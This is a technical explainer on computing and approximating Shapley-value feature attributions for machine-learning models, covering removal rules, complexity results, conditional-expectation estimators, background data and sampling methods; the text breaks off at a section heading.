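# Estimating Shapley values for machine-learning predictions: accuracy and cost of model-agnostic and model-specific methods

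## What is being estimated, and why is it expensive?

A machine-learning model takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, age and debts and return a probability of default. Feature attribution splits a prediction into one number per feature, so the lender or the applicant can see how much the debts raised the probability and how much the income lowered it. One of the most popular ways to make the split is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group of players earns together. Most users encounter it through SHAP, a family of methods and a software package that apply the rule to models.

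In a linear model, dividing a prediction among the features is nearly trivial, because each feature enters through its own coefficient. Tree ensembles and neural networks have no such separate terms, and the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others. Hiding one feature at a time and recording how far the prediction moves can therefore miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrated this with the expression "1 OR 1". The result is still 1 when either input is hidden alone, so both appear irrelevant, although together they determine the result. They therefore considered every subset of the inputs. If 0 and 1 are equally likely for each hidden input, the result is 1 with probability 3/4 when both are hidden, and with certainty when either or both are known. The Shapley value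 divides this gain of 1/4 equally, crediting each input with 1/8.

### The formula and its axioms

Number the features 1 to d and write D for the full set. The explicand is the single input whose prediction needs explaining. A coalition S is a subset of D whose features count as present, at their values in the explicand, while all the others count as absent. A removal rule fixes what replaces the absent features, and the coalition value v(S) is the model output that results. The function v as a whole is the game. Given the game, the Shapley value of feature i is

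$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of i to S, the change in output when i is added to the features already present. The fraction in front is the share of all d! orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in output from adding feature i when the features are added one by one in random order. Each coalition size from 0 to d − 1 has a total weight of 1/d, so the empty coalition alone has as much weight as all the coalitions of any other single size combined.

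This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to v(D) − v(∅), the difference between the actual prediction and the output with every feature absent. Symmetry requires equal values for two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. The dummy axiom requires a value of zero for a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity requires that when one game is the sum of two others, each feature's value in that game is the sum of its values in the other two.

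Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, and derived it from three axioms. These don't include a separate dummy axiom because it follows from a broader form of efficiency. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Shapley value*, states that if only the players in some set T ever affect the outcome, their values sum to v(T). Adding an idle player to T doesn't change v(T), so that player's value must be zero.

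Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the rule to individual predictions of any classifier and introduced a sampling method to make the computation feasible. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that six existing explanation methods all produce a constant plus one number for each present feature, and proved that within this class only the Shapley values have three properties they considered desirable. One of these, "consistency", restricts how attributions may change when the model changes, and is unrelated to statistical consistency. They also divided the approximation methods into two that work for any model and four that exploit a particular type of model.

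### A game with three features

In this example, the model is f = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃, the explicand is (1, 1, 1), and the removal rule sets every absent feature to 0. The three features form eight coalitions.

| Coalition S | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
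| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

For d = 3 the weights in the formula are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for a coalition of one and 1/3 for a coalition of two. Feature 1 adds exactly 1 to whatever coalition it joins, so φ₁ = 1. Feature 2 adds 0 to ∅, 0 to {1}, 2 to {3} and 2 to {1, 3}, which gives

φ₂ = 1/3·0 + 1/6·0 + 1/6·2 + 1/3·2 = 1.

Features 2 and 3 play the same role in the model, so φ₃ = φ₂ = 1 by symmetry. This gives φ = (1, 1, 1), which sums to 3, the value of v(D) − v(∅).

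Štrumbelj and Kononenko give a second way to get the same answer, which is often easier to reason with. They break the game into interactions, where the interaction of a set of features is the part of the output that appears only when all of them are present. This game has two interactions. Feature 1 alone contributes 1, and the pair {2, 3} contributes 2. Each interaction is split equally among its members, and they prove that a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. Features 1, 2 and 3 therefore each have a Shapley value of 1.

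Hiding one feature at a time would give (1, 2, 2) here, because hiding either feature in the interacting pair removes the whole interaction. These values add up to 5, but the prediction is 3. Revealing each feature alone, with the others hidden, gives (1, 0, 0), which misses the interaction.

### The cost of an exact answer

Every coalition value enters the formula for every feature, so one pass through all 2ᵈ coalitions is enough to compute all d Shapley values. But 2ᵈ grows quickly with d. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, thirty have about 1.07 billion, and a hundred have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a million coalition values a second, a computer would need about a millisecond for ten features, 18 minutes for thirty, and 4 × 10¹⁶ years for a hundred, roughly three million times the age of the universe. Many removal rules also average the model's output over a background set of K data rows,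 so each coalition value requires K runs of the model. With K = 100, the 18 minutes become 30 hours for a single explicand.

A method that uses only coalition values needs all of them to compute a Shapley value exactly. Each v(S) has a nonzero weight in the formula, so changing one coalition value changes the answer, and a method that skipped that coalition would miss the change. But with thirty features, a single coalition of fifteen has a weight of only about one in 2.3 billion. Because individual weights are so small, a sample of coalitions can give a close estimate.

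An algorithm that can read the model's internals can compute Shapley values faster for some models, but the problem is NP-hard in general. This means that a fast algorithm for it would also yield fast algorithms for many other problems for which none is known. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves NP-hardness for ensembles of decision trees that classify by majority vote, even under the simplest removal rule, which replaces each absent feature with a fixed value.

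The proof converts 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into the problem of computing a Shapley value. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether any assignment of n true-or-false variables satisfies all c clauses of a logical formula. The proof uses a tree ensemble with one feature per variable plus one extra feature. The explicand is all ones and the replacement values are all zeros, so each coalition of the first n features corresponds to one assignment of the variables. For each clause, the ensemble has a tree that votes 1 if the clause holds and the extra feature is 1. Another c − 1 trees always vote 0. A majority of the 2c − 1 trees needs c votes, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if every clause holds and the extra feature is present. Adding the extra feature to a coalition therefore raises the output by 1 if the coalition's assignment satisfies the formula, and by 0 otherwise. The extra feature's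 Shapley value is above zero exactly when a satisfying assignment exists, so a fast way to compute that value would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

Marzouk and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms under the same removal rule for single decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that sum their trees' outputs. Additivity explains much of the difference between these ensembles and those that take a majority vote. If the prediction is a sum over trees, its Shapley values are the sums of the individual trees' Shapley values, so an algorithm can process each tree separately. A majority vote applies a threshold to the sum, so the Shapley values no longer decompose this way. The problem is also hard for neural networks, again with fixed replacement values.

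Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when the features are statistically independent, computing the Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average prediction. One direction follows from efficiency, since the average prediction equals the actual prediction minus the sum of the Shapley values. For the other direction, they shift each feature's probabilities towards its value in the explicand by several different amounts, compute the average prediction at each setting, and solve a system of linear equations for the total coalition value at each coalition size. The Shapley formula needs only these totals. Shapley values are therefore easy to compute for linear regression but #P-hard (as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula) for logistic regression, which passes a linear score through a curve to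 produce a probability. In practice, explaining a logistic regression's linear score takes very little computation, but explaining the probability computed from that score can be intractable.

These theorems concern exact answers in the worst case. In the 3-SAT construction, a formula with a single satisfying assignment can give the extra feature a Shapley value of one part in billions. A user who would accept an error of 0.01 does not need to distinguish that value from zero. The theorems rule out a fast exact method that works for every model, but they do not rule out fast approximation.

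### Two places where error enters

An approximate Shapley value can be wrong for two reasons. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) organizes its review of the field around this distinction. Error can come from the coalition values, through how the removal rule defines v(S) and how accurately a method computes it. It can also come from the sum over coalitions, because a method that cannot evaluate all 2ᵈ of them has to replace the formula with an approximation that takes less computation.

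Shapley values depend on how v(S) is defined. Replacing absent features in the three-feature game with 0.5 instead of 0 changes the Shapley values to (0.5, 0.75, 0.75). They now sum to 2, because the output with all features absent has risen from 0 to 1. Both sets of values are exact for their own definition of v(S). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, judge that this definition is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. The common options are to replace absent features with fixed values (baseline Shapley values), values drawn regardless of the present features (marginal Shapley values), or values drawn given the present features (conditional Shapley values).

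Under some removal rules, v(S) must also be estimated. If a method uses v(S) + e(S), where e(S) is its error on coalition S, then by additivity its attributions are the true Shapley values plus the Shapley values of the error game e. Summing over more coalitions does not remove the second term. An error that is the same for every coalition cancels out, but one that changes as features are added affects the attributions.

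For the second kind of error the useful vocabulary comes from statistics. Write φ̂ for an estimate of the vector φ. Its mean squared error splits into two terms, as Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set out:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi]\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lVert\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi]-\phi\rVert^2}_{\text{squared bias}}$$

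Variance is the part of an estimator's error that changes from run to run, and bias is the part that remains after averaging over many runs. An estimator is consistent if its error approaches zero as its budget m grows, where m is the number of coalition values it computes for one explanation.

The three-feature game shows the difference between bias and variance. One method draws a random ordering of the features and records how much each adds to the value when it joins the coalition. Half the time feature 2 comes before feature 3 and the estimate is (1, 0, 2); the other half it is (1, 2, 0). These average to the true Shapley values, (1, 1, 1), so the bias is zero and the mean squared error of 2 is all variance. A second method, hiding one feature at a time, gives (1, 2, 2) on every run, so its variance is zero and its squared bias is 2. Each method computes four coalition values, and their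 mean squared errors are equal. Averaging 100 independent orderings reduces the first method's error to 0.02, but repeating the second method doesn't reduce its error because the estimate is the same every time.

An estimator can be consistent without being unbiased. Covert and Lee proved that KernelSHAP, the regression-based estimator from the original SHAP paper, is consistent, but they could not prove that it is unbiased. They therefore constructed a variant that is provably both. Its variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled coalitions, so halving the typical error takes four times as many coalitions.

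### Where the known methods fall

A model-agnostic estimator needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any model, but its estimates usually vary between runs. A model-specific method uses the internal structure of one class of models. It is usually much faster and returns the same answer every time, though that answer may be biased. Chen and colleagues sorted 24 algorithms, 15 model-agnostic and 9 model-specific, and recorded whether each has bias and whether it has variance.

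| | No variance | Some variance |
|---|---|---|
| **No bias** | 3, all model-specific: LinearSHAP, Interventional TreeSHAP, Shallow ShapNets | 5, all model-agnostic, among them KernelSHAP and permutation sampling |
| **Some bias** | 4, all model-specific: Path-dependent TreeSHAP, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, Deep ShapNets | 12, of which 10 are model-agnostic |

A few entries need qualification. KernelSHAP is counted as unbiased because one version has been proved unbiased and the other performed well in experiments. Three of the twelve methods in the last cell can eliminate variance if the user runs enough model evaluations. The top left cell is the most desirable, and its three methods cover linear models, tree models and a restricted kind of neural network with a single hidden layer, but not ordinary deep networks.

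The coalition values account for much of the bottom row. Nine of the 24 algorithms aim at conditional Shapley values, and all nine have bias because each must first estimate how the absent features depend on the present ones. The labels are also relative to each method's target. Interventional TreeSHAP has no bias as an estimate of marginal Shapley values, but a user who wanted conditional ones would get the wrong numbers from it, with no variance to reveal the error.

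## What replaces a missing feature, and how much does the choice matter?

Three removal rules are in common use. Write x_S for the explicand's values on the present features, S̄ for the absent features, and X for a random row of the data. The rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{baseline:}\quad & v(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})\\
\text{marginal:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]\\
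\text{conditional:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

The baseline rule replaces each missing feature with its value in one fixed input b. It runs the model only once per coalition and involves no estimation, but the choice of b can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with gender as a 0/1 feature and a baseline of all zeros. A male explicand's gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, because it matches the baseline, but −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the two models are equivalent. Using the average input as the baseline removes this discrepancy for linear models, but no person has the average value of a 0/1 gender feature.

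In practice, the marginal rule uses K rows from the data as baselines. It fills in the missing features from each row in turn and averages the K model outputs. By additivity, the marginal Shapley values are the average of the K sets of baseline Shapley values. Because the missing features are filled in from the same row, they keep their correlations with each other but lose their correlations with the present features.

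The conditional rule keeps those correlations too. It averages the model's output over the values that the absent features tend to take when the present features have the explicand's values. If the present and absent features are independent, the marginal and conditional rules give the same v(S).

### Credit for an unused feature

Suppose the model is f = 2x₁ + 0·x₂. Both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the explicand is (1, 1). If only x₂ is present, the marginal rule averages over all values of x₁, so the expected output is 0. The conditional rule averages over x₁ given x₂ = 1, which makes higher values of x₁ more likely. The mean of x₁ is then 0.8, so the expected output is 1.6.

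| Coalition S | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | 0 | 1.6 |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 2 |

The marginal Shapley values are (2, 0) and the conditional ones are (1.2, 0.8). Under the conditional values, feature 2 gets 40% of the credit although the model does not use it. With a correlation of 1, the two features would share the credit equally. For the explicand (1, −1), the conditional values are (2.8, −0.8), because x₂ = −1 suggests a low x₁ and feature 1 gets extra credit for being higher than expected.

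None of this violates the dummy axiom, because that axiom applies to the game, and feature 2 changes v(S) in the conditional game. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a stricter axiom that applies to the model. It requires a feature's attribution to be zero if changing the feature never changes f. Marginal values satisfy this axiom, but conditional values can violate it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, demonstrated the effect on data from NHANES, a US health survey. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They then computed attributions for all five features, estimating the conditional expectations from the sample mean and covariance and assuming the data were Gaussian. BMI's marginal values were zero,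 but its conditional values were not, because BMI correlates with features that the model uses. Including BMI among the features to explain therefore shifted conditional importance from the other features to BMI, even though the model was unchanged.

### True to the model or true to the data

Supporters of marginal values want an attribution to describe the function that the model computes. Marginal values can show that a model uses BMI and ignores weight, which helps with debugging. However, computing them involves running the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a very large waist paired with a very low BMI. This does no harm in a linear model, because each feature has the same effect everywhere. But a flexible model may give arbitrary predictions for inputs unlike any in its training data, and those predictions affect the marginal values.

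Conditional values avoid such inputs and can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through features correlated with it. But they make it hard to tell which features the model actually uses. As Chen, Janizek and colleagues note, a simple correlation analysis can also find these correlated features.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application, and it reports one experiment in support of each. The first used a logistic regression trained to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, the experiment ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their means. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This test favours marginal values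 almost by construction, because for a linear score with coefficients βᵢ and feature means μᵢ, the marginal Shapley value βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is exactly how much the score falls when feature i moves to its mean. Still, it is a reasonable test of what an applicant wants to know, since changing a feature the model doesn't use cannot change the lender's decision.

The second experiment used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. After a lasso (a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero) was fitted, the genes were ranked by average absolute Shapley value. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal ranking at every position in the list. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional values return some credit to the dropped genes. An elastic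 net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated genes, spread credit similarly with marginal values, so training a different model is another way to share credit among correlated features.

Some researchers would instead choose what replaces a missing feature using a causal graph, which records which features cause which. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical for most applications because the graph is usually unknown. The marginal rule can be interpreted causally, as an intervention on the model's inputs, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a person actually lost weight.

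### Can exact values mislead about relevance?

Another objection applies to both rules. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that even exact Shapley values can be wrong about which features matter. They define relevance logically. A set of features guarantees the prediction if keeping those features at the explicand's values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that has no unnecessary members, and irrelevant otherwise.

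A two-feature decision tree shows how Shapley values can conflict with feature relevance. Its inputs are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When x₂ = 1, the output is 1. When x₂ = 0, the output is 0 if x₁ = 1 and 4 if x₁ = 0. For the explicand (1, 1), x₂ = 1 alone guarantees the output, so feature 2 is relevant and feature 1 is not. The coalition values are v(∅) = 1.5, v({1}) = 0.5, v({2}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 1, which give φ₁ = −0.5 and φ₂ = 0, so only the irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value. Feature 2 gets zero because it lowers the expected output by 0.5 when added first and raises it by 0.5 when added second. Marginal and conditional removal give the same result here because the inputs are independent.

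*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value, ahead of three relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), a reply from the same research group, argues that the fault lies entirely in the choice of v and that the Shapley formula itself is sound. For example, if v(S) is 1 when the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 when they don't, the tree above has Shapley values of (0, 1), as the logical definition requires. In this game, a feature's value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) makes that a requirement for any game used in explanation. But *Shapley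 Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no score that meets the requirement can be tractable for those classes.

The objection is strongest for classifiers with a few discrete outputs. If a model returns a continuous risk score, guaranteeing the exact score usually requires fixing nearly every feature the model uses, so the criterion counts almost all of them as relevant. Shapley values also have a different purpose, which is to explain how the prediction came to differ from the average. In the tree, x₁ = 1 does lower the expected output when x₂ is unknown. But a user who reads a large attribution as "this feature decided the outcome" can be wrong, and more computation will not correct that mistake.

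### Estimating conditional expectations

Marginal removal needs no further modelling, but running the model K times per coalition can still take a lot of computation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained 9,000 credit predictions using 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows. This required about 920 million model evaluations and took around 24 hours on one GPU.

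Conditional removal requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones. This can rarely be estimated directly, because hardly any rows match the explicand exactly on several continuous features. One remedy, the empirical method, gives more weight to training rows that are close to the explicand on the present features. The result approaches that of the marginal rule if distant rows count as close, but a strict definition of closeness leaves too few rows for a reliable average.

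Other methods fit a model of the data, draw values for the absent features from it, and average f over the draws. The simplest assumes that the features are jointly Gaussian. Split the mean μ and covariance Σ into blocks for the present and absent features. Given x_S, the absent features are then Gaussian with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

and a covariance that also has a closed form. If the data are not Gaussian, the draws are wrong and the bias can be large. A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption by keeping each feature's observed distribution and treating only the dependence between features as Gaussian.

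Generative models make weaker assumptions about the data's distribution. One type fits a decision tree for each coalition and draws the absent values from training rows that fall in the same leaf as the explicand. Another, VAEAC, trains a single neural network to fill in any set of missing features. Generative models are biased when they learn the conditional distributions imperfectly, and this bias is hard to check because each coalition has its own distribution.

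Regression can estimate the conditional expectation without drawing values for the missing features. The conditional expectation is the prediction of f(X) from X_S alone that minimizes expected squared error, so a method can fit a separate regression for each coalition, with the model's outputs as the target. This takes 2ᵈ − 2 regressions, and each is biased if its form cannot capture how the average output depends on the present features. Some earlier methods instead retrained the predictor on the original outcomes for each coalition, but the retrained models may behave quite differently from the one being explained.

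A masked surrogate replaces all these regressions with one model g, which takes an input with some features hidden and predicts the original model's output. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,S}\bigl[\bigl(f(X)-g(X_S,S)\bigr)^2\bigr]$$

over random rows and random coalitions. After that, each v(S) takes one run of g. The bias comes from whatever g fails to learn, and g has a difficult job because it must cover every coalition at once.

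Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared all of these approaches. They simulated eight Gaussian features with a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbouring features, trained models on 1,000 rows, and explained 250 predictions. Because they knew the true distribution, they could compute the true conditional Shapley values to any precision.

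The marginal rule was close to the best option when features were uncorrelated, but became one of the worst as the correlation rose. The Gaussian and copula methods were the most accurate in most settings with correlated features, but the simulated data satisfied their assumption exactly. The Gaussian method did worse on skewed, heavy-tailed data from a Burr distribution, where a method that assumed that distribution was the most accurate and VAEAC was generally second. Separate regressions improved relative to the other methods as the correlation grew, and did best when their form resembled the model's. For example, linear regression was the most accurate method for a purely linear model, but did poorly once the model contained interactions.

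True values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and colleagues scored each method by the average squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S). In expectation, this score equals the estimator's actual squared error plus a constant that is the same for every method. It can therefore rank methods on one dataset, but it doesn't show how close the best one is to the truth. In the table below, lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

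| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Red wine, 11 features | Adult income, 14 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | not applicable |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Best separate regression | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Neural masked surrogate | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

The abalone features are body measurements of shellfish, with an average correlation of 0.89. On this data, the marginal rule's mean squared error for the conditional v(S) is about 7.5 higher than that of the best methods. Results from a marginal estimator on such data will be badly wrong if read as conditional values.

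Separate regressions come first or tie for first in every column, but this row shows only the best of several regression types, chosen after the results were known. The best type also varied. It was a random forest on the wine data and boosted trees on the income data, in each case the same type as the model being explained. In the simulations, the researchers tuned the regressions and surrogates but not the Gaussian or generative methods, and they acknowledge that this gave the tuned methods an unfair advantage.

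Computing time may rule some of these methods out. In one simulation with eight features, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes of processor time for 250 explanations, nearly all of it spent running the original model. Projection pursuit, a flexible type of separate regression, took under two minutes to train and then produced all 250 explanations in less than a second. But the number of regressions doubles with each added feature. On the income data, which has 14 features, the boosted-tree regressions took 35 days of processor time, VAEAC about five and a half days, and the neural surrogate about three and a half.

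With more than a couple of dozen features, fitting a separate model for every coalition is infeasible, which leaves methods like VAEAC and the masked surrogate. Chen and colleagues prefer the surrogate because it is easier to train and, in an earlier study by Frye and colleagues, was more accurate than a generative model. In the table, however, VAEAC outperformed the neural surrogate on three of the four datasets. The surrogate's performance also depends on how it is trained. Olsen's group gave the network explicit information about which features were hidden and trained it on each row twice, swapping the hidden and visible features the second time. Their version outperformed Frye's in most settings. The *shapr* (2025) package, for R and Python, offers both the sampling and the regression approaches. For tree models, path-dependent removal is a shortcut that approximates conditional averages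 using the training-row counts in a tree's branches, but it has its own bias.

### Choosing the background set

Marginal Shapley values depend on the K background rows that supply values for the missing features. An analyst can choose these rows to answer a particular question. For example, if the rows are all older men, the attributions explain why one man's predicted risk differs from the average for older men. More often, the rows are meant to represent the whole dataset, and using only some of the dataset's rows introduces error.

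With random rows, this error has no bias, and its typical size is proportional to 1/√K. For a linear model, the estimated attribution is βᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the background mean of feature i. If σᵢ is that feature's standard deviation, the error has a standard deviation of |βᵢ|σᵢ/√K. With K = 100, that is a tenth of |βᵢ|σᵢ, the typical size of the attribution. Evaluating more coalitions doesn't reduce this error, because every coalition uses the same rows.

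Han Yuan and colleagues found in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) that larger background sets gave more stable SHAP values and rankings for deep-learning models. They recommend a trial run with about 100 rows to measure the computation required, then the largest set the user's computing resources allow. Hwang and colleagues measured the benefit of larger sets on a credit dataset with ten features. They could evaluate all 1,024 coalitions, so the choice of background rows was the main remaining source of randomness. For one neural network, two runs with different random rows disagreed about the top three features 49% of the time when each used 100 rows and 19% of the time when each used 1,600.

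A popular way to reduce computation is to group the data into K clusters with k-means and use the cluster centres as the background set. Chen and colleagues suggest this for small K because the centres cover the data more evenly than a few random rows. However, a cluster centre is an average, and for a nonlinear model the output at an average input differs from the average output. If f(x) = x² and the data are −1 and 1, the average output is 1, but the output at their centre is 0. The resulting attributions are therefore Shapley values of a slightly different game.

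Hwang's group used the same credit data to compare three kinds of 100-row background set with the full training set of 36,000 rows. The distances in the table are ranges across five types of model. The last column covers only the decision tree, because the outputs of some neural networks differed slightly between the runs being compared.

| Background set | Mean distance from full-background values | Explanations with a different top three (decision tree) |
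|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 0.006–0.010 | 6% |
| Kernel thinning | 0.006–0.009 | 16% |
| k-means | 0.026–0.051 | 89% |

The k-means explanations hardly changed between runs, so a user who checked only for stability would have preferred the least accurate option.

Kernel thinning, a form of distribution compression, selects rows from the data so that the averages of a broad class of smooth functions over those rows stay close to their averages over the full dataset. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) proved a bound on the error in a marginal v(S). The bound is proportional to the gap between the selected rows and the full dataset, which kernel thinning minimizes. In tests on neural networks for five tabular datasets, using about √n of the n available rows, kernel thinning cut the error of permutation-based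 SHAP estimates by 21% to 45% compared with the same number of random rows. Across their wider experiments, random sampling often needed two to three times as many rows to match it. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second, whereas computing KernelSHAP values for 9,000 explicands with 128 background rows took half an hour.

Hwang's results are less favourable. Kernel thinning and random rows gave values almost equally far from the full-background values, and on the decision tree random rows preserved the top three features more often. Kernel thinning takes so little computation that it is worth trying, but the evidence doesn't justify keeping K small because of it.

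## How do sampling estimators work, and how fast does their error fall?

A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so a random sample of those contributions can estimate it. Sampling estimators differ in how they choose the contributions and in how many features' estimates each coalition value contributes to. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) lists a 1960 paper by Mann and Shapley among the early examples of this approach.

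### One feature at a time

IME (Interactions-based Method for Explanation) is the sampling method that Štrumbelj and Kononenko introduced in 2010. It estimates each feature separately. For feature i, it repeats four steps and averages the results:

1. Draw a random ordering of the features and a random row y.
2. Build an input with the explicand's values for i and for every feature before i in the ordering, and y's values for the rest.
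3. Build a second input that is identical except that feature i also takes its value from y.
4. Run the model on both inputs and record the difference.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew y uniformly from all combinations of feature values. Drawing it from the data instead gives marginal Shapley values. Either way, the estimate is unbiased, and its variance after M draws is σᵢ²/M, where σᵢ² is the variance of a single difference.

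Each draw runs the model twice, whereas averaging both coalition values over K background rows would take 2K runs. Let σ_o² be the variance between orderings and σ_r² the variance between rows within an ordering. With R pairs of runs and K fresh rows for each ordering, the variance of the estimate is (Kσ_o² + σ_r²)/R. For a fixed number of runs, this is smallest with one row per ordering (K = 1).

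In the three-feature game f = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃, feature 2 contributes 0 or 2 with equal probability. The standard deviation of one contribution is 1, so after M orderings the standard error (the typical size of the error) is 1/√M. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 orderings, 0.05 takes 400, and 0.01 takes 10,000.

For other games the standard error is σᵢ/√M, so the number of draws needed is proportional to σᵢ². If the model returns a probability, σᵢ² cannot exceed 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that in this worst case, about 65,000 draws per feature would put 99% of estimates within 0.01 of the exact value, regardless of the number of features. The largest variance they measured on 23 datasets was 0.44, which would require about 29,000 draws per feature for the same accuracy. In their tests on small synthetic datasets, about 1,000 draws per feature gave a reasonably low error,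 and more than 10,000 gave estimates very close to the exact values. Models that had learned little from their data needed the fewest draws because their outputs hardly varied.

### One ordering for every feature

Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, proposed a method now known as ApproShapley or permutation sampling. It draws an ordering, adds the features one by one, and credits each feature with the change when it joins. In the three-feature game, the ordering 3, 1, 2 gives:

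| Step | Coalition | v(S) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ∅ | 0 | |
| Add feature 3 | {3} | 0 | φ₃ estimate: 0 |
| Add feature 1 | {1, 3} | 1 | φ₁ estimate: 1 |
| Add feature 2 | {1, 2, 3} | 3 | φ₂ estimate: 2 |

A single random ordering can be used to estimate every feature's Shapley value, because the set of features that come before each one follows the distribution in the Shapley formula. The contributions within an ordering depend on each other, but this does not bias the estimates.

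The method also roughly halves the computation. Consecutive steps in the table share a coalition value, so d + 1 values give d contributions, whereas IME needs 2d. The values v(∅) and v(D) are the same for every ordering, so each further ordering takes only d − 1 new values.

The contributions add up to the prediction difference because the intermediate values cancel:

$$[v(\{3\})-v(\varnothing)]+[v(\{1,3\})-v(\{3\})]+[v(D)-v(\{1,3\})]=v(D)-v(\varnothing)$$

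Every ordering therefore satisfies the efficiency axiom, and so does the average over orderings. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that the same holds within any group of features that does not interact with the rest. Here, the values of features 2 and 3 add up to exactly 2 in every ordering, and only the split between them is uncertain. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual values are accurate.

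A budget of m coalition values pays for about m/(d − 1) orderings, so the variance is about σᵢ²(d − 1)/m. If σᵢ² stays the same, a model with twice as many features needs about twice the budget. The number of orderings grows much more slowly. A proof in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every feature's error is below ε after

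$$M \ge \frac{2r^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

orderings, where r is the range of the coalition values. For a probability output, an error of 0.01 and 99% confidence, this comes to about 152,000 orderings with ten features and 198,000 with a hundred. These are worst-case guarantees, and most models need far fewer.

The 1/√M rate applies to independent orderings. Mitchell and colleagues developed ways to cover the possible orderings more evenly, by spreading points over a sphere and converting each into an ordering. According to Chen and colleagues, paired sampling, a simpler method that also evaluates each coalition's complement, does nearly as well.

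### Sampling by inclusion probability

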